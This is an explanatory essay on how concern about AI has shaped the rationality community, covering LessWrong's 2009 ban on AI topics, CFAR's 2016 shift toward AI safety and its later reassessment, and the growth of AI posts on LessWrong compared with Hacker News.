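Some general training does transfer. Richard Nisbett and colleagues found in 1988 that two years of graduate study in psychology greatly improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday problems, while studying chemistry did not. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, less than an hour of training in probability and common biases made volunteers' forecasts about 6–11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. These gains are useful but far too small to replace knowledge of a subject.

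Knowing a subject isn't enough to forecast it well. Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that they were hardly more accurate within their specialities than outside them. Many AI researchers took part in the 2012–13 survey that ranked cognitive science above neural networks. An engineer may wait decades to learn whether a forecast was right, far longer than it takes to learn whether a program works.

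Yudkowsky wanted the same person to understand both the technical subject and the errors people make in judgment. His example was Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Physicists expected four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. An expert on overconfidence who couldn't follow the physics would have had little chance of finding the missing reaction. But a physicist who knew how often such calculations leave something out might have insisted on a larger safety margin.

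A field can also build general lessons about reasoning into its methods. In 2009 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that studying rationality wouldn't make someone a much better doctor, because medicine already had more good techniques than most doctors used. He guessed that a course in statistics and common biases could improve performance in some fields by 10–20%, and that further study would add little. Others replied that those medical techniques had come from people who thought carefully about evidence. Yudkowsky cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who had fought to convince doctors that their clinical judgment was no better than simple formulas.

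Both sides of that exchange describe how evidence-based medicine works. A randomised trial protects patients from a doctor's wishful thinking even if the doctor has never heard of confirmation bias. AI companies could do something similar by having researchers write down what they expect a new model to be able to do before testing it. The predictions would require detailed knowledge of AI, and the test results would give researchers the kind of feedback that helped Alpert and Raiffa's volunteers.

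## Whether artificial minds distract rationality groups from their purpose

A subject can be relevant to good reasoning and still take up so much of a group's time that its members neglect everything else. It can also influence which methods they teach and which people they listen to. Members of the rationality community have worried about both dangers since before LessWrong opened, and many of those who worried also thought AI was the most important problem.

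### The two-month ban

In early 2009 Yudkowsky was still writing on Overcoming Bias, and many of his recent posts were about the singularity, the idea that AI might improve itself until it far exceeded human intelligence. In a February post he apologised to readers who weren't interested, admitting that he had written too much about it because the ideas had been building up for years. LessWrong was about to open, and he announced that for its first two months nobody should discuss the singularity or "Friendly AI", his name for a very powerful AI that would be safe for humanity.

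According to LessWrong's *Topic That Must Not Be Named*, the ban ran until the end of April and also covered artificial general intelligence. Members jokingly extended it to "the Institute that Must not Be Named", meaning Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Yudkowsky wanted to restore the balance of subjects, and he feared that a site for a general audience would narrow and disappear if AI took it over. He also thought some subjects tend to drive people crazy even when there is truth in them. His examples included quantum mechanics, Gödel's theorem, consciousness and AI.

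Yudkowsky's least obvious reason was that Friendly AI seemed to reduce people's enthusiasm for the work that had to come first. Building a safe AI required a theory, which required theorists, and finding them required money and public interest, so someone might have to start by handing out flyers about rationality. A person who thinks the flyers will both improve people's reasoning and help make AI safe should be keener to hand them out than a person who expects only the first benefit. Yudkowsky thought that such people were in fact less keen, because flyers seem dull next to building an AI.

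He compared this with a lawyer who volunteers at a soup kitchen. The lawyer could do more good by working an extra hour and using the money to pay five people to serve soup, but volunteering keeps the lawyer interested and makes a later donation more likely. Research on Friendly AI had few jobs like that for outsiders, while a campaign for rationality would have many.

His evidence was mostly his own experience. He had spent years trying to start a movement around the singularity, and it "just wasn't getting traction". But he also said people were readier to hear about rationality, which could explain the difference even if no enthusiasm was lost.

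He was open about his plan to produce rationalists first and then persuade some of them to work on AI. He thought this would work only if he cared about the community for its own sake and accepted that many members would never join his cause. After the ban, he wanted Friendly AI to be one cause among several, with readers voting down anyone who kept steering conversations towards their own cause.

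The same choice can sometimes be best for both a stated purpose and a hidden one, though one reader objected that this won't happen and that nobody can therefore serve the stated purpose faithfully while pursuing the hidden one. Suppose a rationality site that rarely mentions AI attracts 10,000 readers and 1% go on to work on AI, while a site full of AI attracts 2,000 and 4% do. The first produces 100 recruits and the second 80, so rarely mentioning AI serves both purposes. But if 6% of the second site's readers went on to work on AI, it would produce 120 recruits, and a founder who mainly wanted recruits would have a reason to fill the site with AI.

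Other readers disagreed about whether there was too much AI or too little. One had arrived two months earlier for the AI posts and begged Yudkowsky to bring them back. Another thought the singularity movement already had too much support. A later commenter said the post showed why LessWrong should separate from the institute, since refining the art of human rationality was an excellent mission by itself. Someone replied that other causes could recruit on the site too, and asked why none had, given that Yudkowsky had repeatedly said they would be welcome. Part of the reason may be that his first readers had followed him there and shared his interests, which a short ban couldn't change.

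We can't tell whether the ban helped. It began when the site did, so there was no earlier period to compare it with, and nobody opened a similar site without a ban.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit organisation that teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. It existed partly because of concern about AI. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes an account in which Yudkowsky found that people struggled to think clearly about the risks of AI. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who worked at his institute, volunteered to find a way to overcome this. CFAR nevertheless described itself as "cause-neutral", meaning that it would teach people to reason well for whatever purpose they chose.

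That changed in December 2016, when Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would try to improve reasoning among the fairly small groups of people working on threats to humanity's survival, especially AI. She argued that poor collective thinking held back AI safety work more than a shortage of supporters did.

CFAR would therefore focus on AI researchers and students, effective altruists who wanted careers that did as much good as possible, and enthusiasts trying to understand how thinking works. She asked readers whether they would rather reason badly themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker who reasoned badly.

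She promised that CFAR would spread thinking skills rather than its own opinions about AI, because making AI safe is a research problem and nobody yet had an answer for others to copy. She called this "Brier-boosting". The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy by squaring the difference between the forecast probability of an event and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

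Commenters pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so nobody should want to boost it. One also showed that it treats small probabilities oddly. These are the scores for an event that does happen, next to those from a logarithmic rule that the commenter preferred:

| Probability given | Brier score, (1 − p)² | Logarithmic score, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
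| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 1 in a million | 1.00 | 13.82 |

The last two forecasters have nearly the same Brier score, although one was far more wrong than the other. This is awkward for an organisation concerned with disasters that many people consider very unlikely.

In a follow-up for CFAR nine days later, Salamon explained which parts of its neutrality CFAR would keep. Staff would give participants all the information they would want, including information the staff thought was misleading, and would introduce them to skilled thinkers, whatever their views. They would also avoid methods that would work less well if participants knew the reasoning behind them. But CFAR was too small to serve every use of rationality equally. Salamon admitted that she had mishandled the matter with two colleagues who joined in 2012 to create a cause-neutral organisation, and blamed poor planning, not deceit.

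### Would the cause bend the methods?

One donor, a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended an early training camp, expected to stop giving. The lawyer worried mainly that CFAR's techniques were still new and easy to distort. If CFAR officially held that AI was the most important cause, and its staff worked and socialised mostly with people who agreed, they would be tempted to look for and teach only methods of reasoning that supported that view. They would also miss techniques that people with other interests might invent.

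The lawyer added that it would be hard to notice if this went wrong. Anyone can look up the average global temperature or count nuclear warheads, but a layperson can't tell whether AI has become less dangerous. Experts might be able to tell, but if CFAR had trained the best of them, they might be reluctant to accuse it of failure.

The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run some courses for AI researchers, but objected to replacing all the public courses with them, for example by going from two of each per quarter to four for researchers. That would train more researchers, but CFAR would stop learning from everyone else, and the lawyer thought this loss would make AI more dangerous overall.

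Other critics were closer to CFAR's own position. One agreed that AI safety was important but feared that participants would feel more pressure to accept this without thinking it through, and suggested two organisations. Someone who had enjoyed a workshop that May responded to CFAR's announcement by saying they had been willing to attend partly because it seemed separate from MIRI. They were very sceptical of MIRI's AI work and didn't want friends to associate them with it. The new focus therefore risked losing at least one sceptic, though one person's account isn't enough to tell how many others it would keep away.

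A defender of the change replied that it would help people cooperate, because members of a group can make plans that depend on one another when they all know that the others are committed to AI safety. Defenders also pointed to what CFAR had already achieved. The physicist Max Tegmark and the programmer Jaan Tallinn had attended its workshops, then helped to found the Future of Life Institute and organise a conference that brought Elon Musk together with leading AI researchers. Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety.

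These results are impressive if CFAR deserves some of the credit, but they came while CFAR was officially cause-neutral. So they support the lawyer's argument at least as well as they support the change.

Another reply was that anyone who missed a neutral organisation could start one. A second donor, who had also stopped giving, offered to fund such an organisation more generously than they had funded CFAR. Others said they would keep supporting CFAR as it was.

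In a discussion that Zolayvar (2016) started that month, Salamon said CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", though she added that she hadn't worked out how to put this clearly. Her view resembles Yudkowsky's position in 2009, that teaching rationality helps the cause only if the teachers also value rationality for itself. That attitude is hard to maintain in an organisation that chooses its students for their usefulness to the cause.

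### What Salamon concluded later

CFAR (2025) says it was active from 2012 to 2020 and then mostly quiet until mid-2025. In a December 2025 fundraising post for CFAR, Salamon conceded part of what its critics had feared. She wrote that she had been scared about AI all the time and had judged participants mainly by whether they might do good AI safety work, give money or spread the community's ideas. She had been too tired to take much interest in people whose unfamiliar skills might have broadened her outlook. She thought she and other leaders had also narrowed the alumni community.

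Funding had a similar influence. Most donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought CFAR would reduce the danger in some other way.

Salamon's account is more informative than the predictions from 2016, because she was there and was criticising her own conduct. She was also raising money for a new version of CFAR, which gave her a reason to contrast it with the old one. Her account supports the fear about people better than the fear about methods, since she describes ignoring some participants but doesn't say that CFAR dropped a technique because it led people away from AI.

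The narrowing was already under way before 2016, when CFAR still called itself cause-neutral, so the new mission can't be the only cause. Keeping the old mission probably wouldn't have prevented it.

CFAR no longer tries to recruit people to AI safety or to influence what happens with AI. Its instructors work part-time, and about two-thirds of the workshop material comes from the old courses. Salamon says CFAR has not yet shown that it can cover its costs this way, and that she would rather close it than go back.

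She thought a workshop in November 2025 had avoided the old problems. In the most popular activity, participants took turns working on whatever they liked while a partner helped. Earlier activities like this had left many people feeling hurried or even attacked. But CFAR had changed its staffing and some of its teaching as well as its attitude to AI, so any of these changes could explain the improvement.

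In June 2026, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, by Kingsley and pregreene, advertised another workshop for that autumn. The workshop was meant to feel like a "mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists", and the announcement didn't mention AI safety. One donor to the revived CFAR thought it was overlooking AI as a tool for reasoning. People can now use AI to make rough estimates, plan backwards from a goal or mediate a disagreement, so learning to reason well may increasingly mean learning to reason with AI's help. On this view, AI belongs in the workshops whatever anyone thinks of it as a cause.

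### AI fills LessWrong's front page

LessWrong never repeated its ban, and in 2022 AI came to dominate the site. Raemon, who helps run the site, wrote in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* that none of its core topics had accounted for more than 30% of posts in 2021. From April 2022, AI posts increased sharply and often filled almost the entire front page.

Raemon suggested several causes. Yudkowsky had published two very pessimistic posts about humanity's chances of surviving AI, and companies had announced powerful new systems, including the language model PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2. Programmes that recruited people to AI safety research had also started to bring in new writers.

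The number of posts about rationality and other subjects stayed about the same. So AI doesn't seem to have stopped people from writing about those subjects, at least at first, but it did make the posts harder to find. If a site has 30 posts a week about AI and 70 about everything else, and the AI posts increase to 130, the other 70 fall from 70% of the total to 35%.

Raemon had two main worries. The first was that LessWrong had benefited from having varied people think about varied things, and newcomers who saw only AI might leave before contributing anything else. The second was that the community could lose its habit of thinking carefully about confusing problems if people discussed only AI. Raemon thought that AI work needed rationality and that this habit was the community's main advantage in AI safety. At least one prominent AI researcher disagreed that rationality was so important.

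Some people wanted to move the AI posts to the Alignment Forum, a related site for selected work on AI safety. Raemon replied that AI was central to many of LessWrong's other interests, and that asking how to build an ideally rational mind from scratch was an important way to study rationality. Raemon's second point is close to Yudkowsky's claim that designing a mind teaches people about using one. It is a good defence of posts about the principles of reasoning, but a weaker one for posts about AI companies or the details of training a language model.

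### Readers who left, hid or filtered

Many of the readers who replied to Raemon had already changed how they used LessWrong. One visited less often and read almost none of the AI posts, because there were too many and few explained what they added to earlier work. Another, who followed the site through a news feed, skipped most posts and had concluded that the site was really about AI, with rationality as an afterthought.

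Some readers found discussions of AI distressing rather than boring. One, who lived in a rural area and had no technical background, said they caused severe anxiety. This reader had hidden all posts labelled as AI but was close to blocking the site, because unlabelled posts and passing references still got through. When other commenters suggested contributing to AI safety, the reader took this as an invitation to risk the family's livelihood and be anxious all the time.

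Other readers liked the change. One long-standing member came almost entirely for the AI posts and valued LessWrong because its members thought about AI differently from mainstream researchers.

These accounts show that AI posts drove some people away, but not how many. People who felt strongly were the most likely to reply, and anyone who had already left for good probably never saw the question. The replies could therefore overstate or understate the number.

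LessWrong already let readers adjust what they saw. The site ranks posts partly by "karma", a score based on readers' votes, and a reader can add karma to posts on a topic or subtract it. If a reader subtracts 25 from AI posts and adds 25 to posts about rationality, an AI post with 60 karma counts as 35 and a rationality post with 20 counts as 45. But an AI post with 150 karma still counts as 125, more than either. Some members wanted to multiply karma instead, which would make strong preferences easier to express. One pointed out that a large multiplier would push a post with negative karma far down the list, even if the reader had asked for more posts on that topic.

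Filters also depend on accurate labels. One reader set the largest available penalty for AI, then hid the topic completely, but still saw so many AI posts that the reader often labelled them by hand and reloaded the page. A member of the site's team promised to give higher priority to prompting authors to label their own posts.

Most of the team's other remedies were meant to make rationality more visible. The team assembled a selection of the site's founding essays that a newcomer could read in a weekend, since the full collection had about 400. They rotated older series on the front page and limited the site's random recommendations to posts about rationality and how the world works. They also arranged for the CFAR handbook to appear on the site in instalments. In January 2023 they began promoting posts on those two subjects by default.

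One commenter warned that if people used filters to sort themselves into separate groups, they might each be happier, but the site would lose some of the benefit of having them all in one place. This loss was Raemon's first worry.

### Comparing LessWrong with elsewhere

The remedies don't seem to have restored the old balance. By August 2026 LessWrong listed 20,017 posts under AI, 8,043 under world modelling and 5,966 under rationality. The seven core topics had 46,716 entries in total, which may count some posts more than once because a post can have several labels. At least 43% of the posts with a core label were therefore about AI.

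These figures cover the site's whole history, so they don't give the share for 2025 or 2026. But if AI's share before 2021 was similar to its share in 2021, its share after 2021 must have been well above 43% to raise the overall figure that far.

AI has become a bigger subject almost everywhere, so some of this would have happened whatever LessWrong did. In *How much of Hacker News is AI?*, beekthos (2026) counted how often "AI" appeared in post titles on Hacker News, a popular technology forum. It was in 0.8% of titles in January 2022, 10.9% in 2025 and 14.4% in 2026. With related terms such as "GPT" and the names of AI companies included, the figure was 16.1% in 2025 and 21.9% in 2026.

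A count of words in titles will miss many posts that LessWrong would label as AI, so we can't compare the levels directly, but we can compare the timing. The share on Hacker News didn't exceed 5% in any month until February 2023, ten months after the surge on LessWrong. That suggests that LessWrong's surge owed a lot to the community's own concerns, such as Yudkowsky's pessimistic posts, and that wider public interest came later.

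Language models have also revived Yudkowsky's old worry that AI unsettles people's thinking. *Raemon's Shortform* reports that 10 to 20 new users a day submit a post to LessWrong claiming to have discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a chatbot. At that rate, the site would receive about 3,700 to 7,300 of these posts in a year, compared with the 5,966 posts it has listed under rationality in its whole history.

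Raemon describes the writers as delusional and suspects that chatbots recommend LessWrong to them. But they formed their beliefs while talking to chatbots, so banning the subject on LessWrong would protect readers from the posts but do little for the writers.

LessWrong could study crowding out by showing a random half of its new visitors a front page with few AI posts and the other half the usual one, then comparing how many return and what they go on to write. It would need to repeat this with established members, who probably like the current mix less than recent members do, as one reader pointed out in reply to Raemon. Counting visits wouldn't be enough because, as another reader noted, LessWrong doesn't sell advertising and some people might be better off spending less time there.
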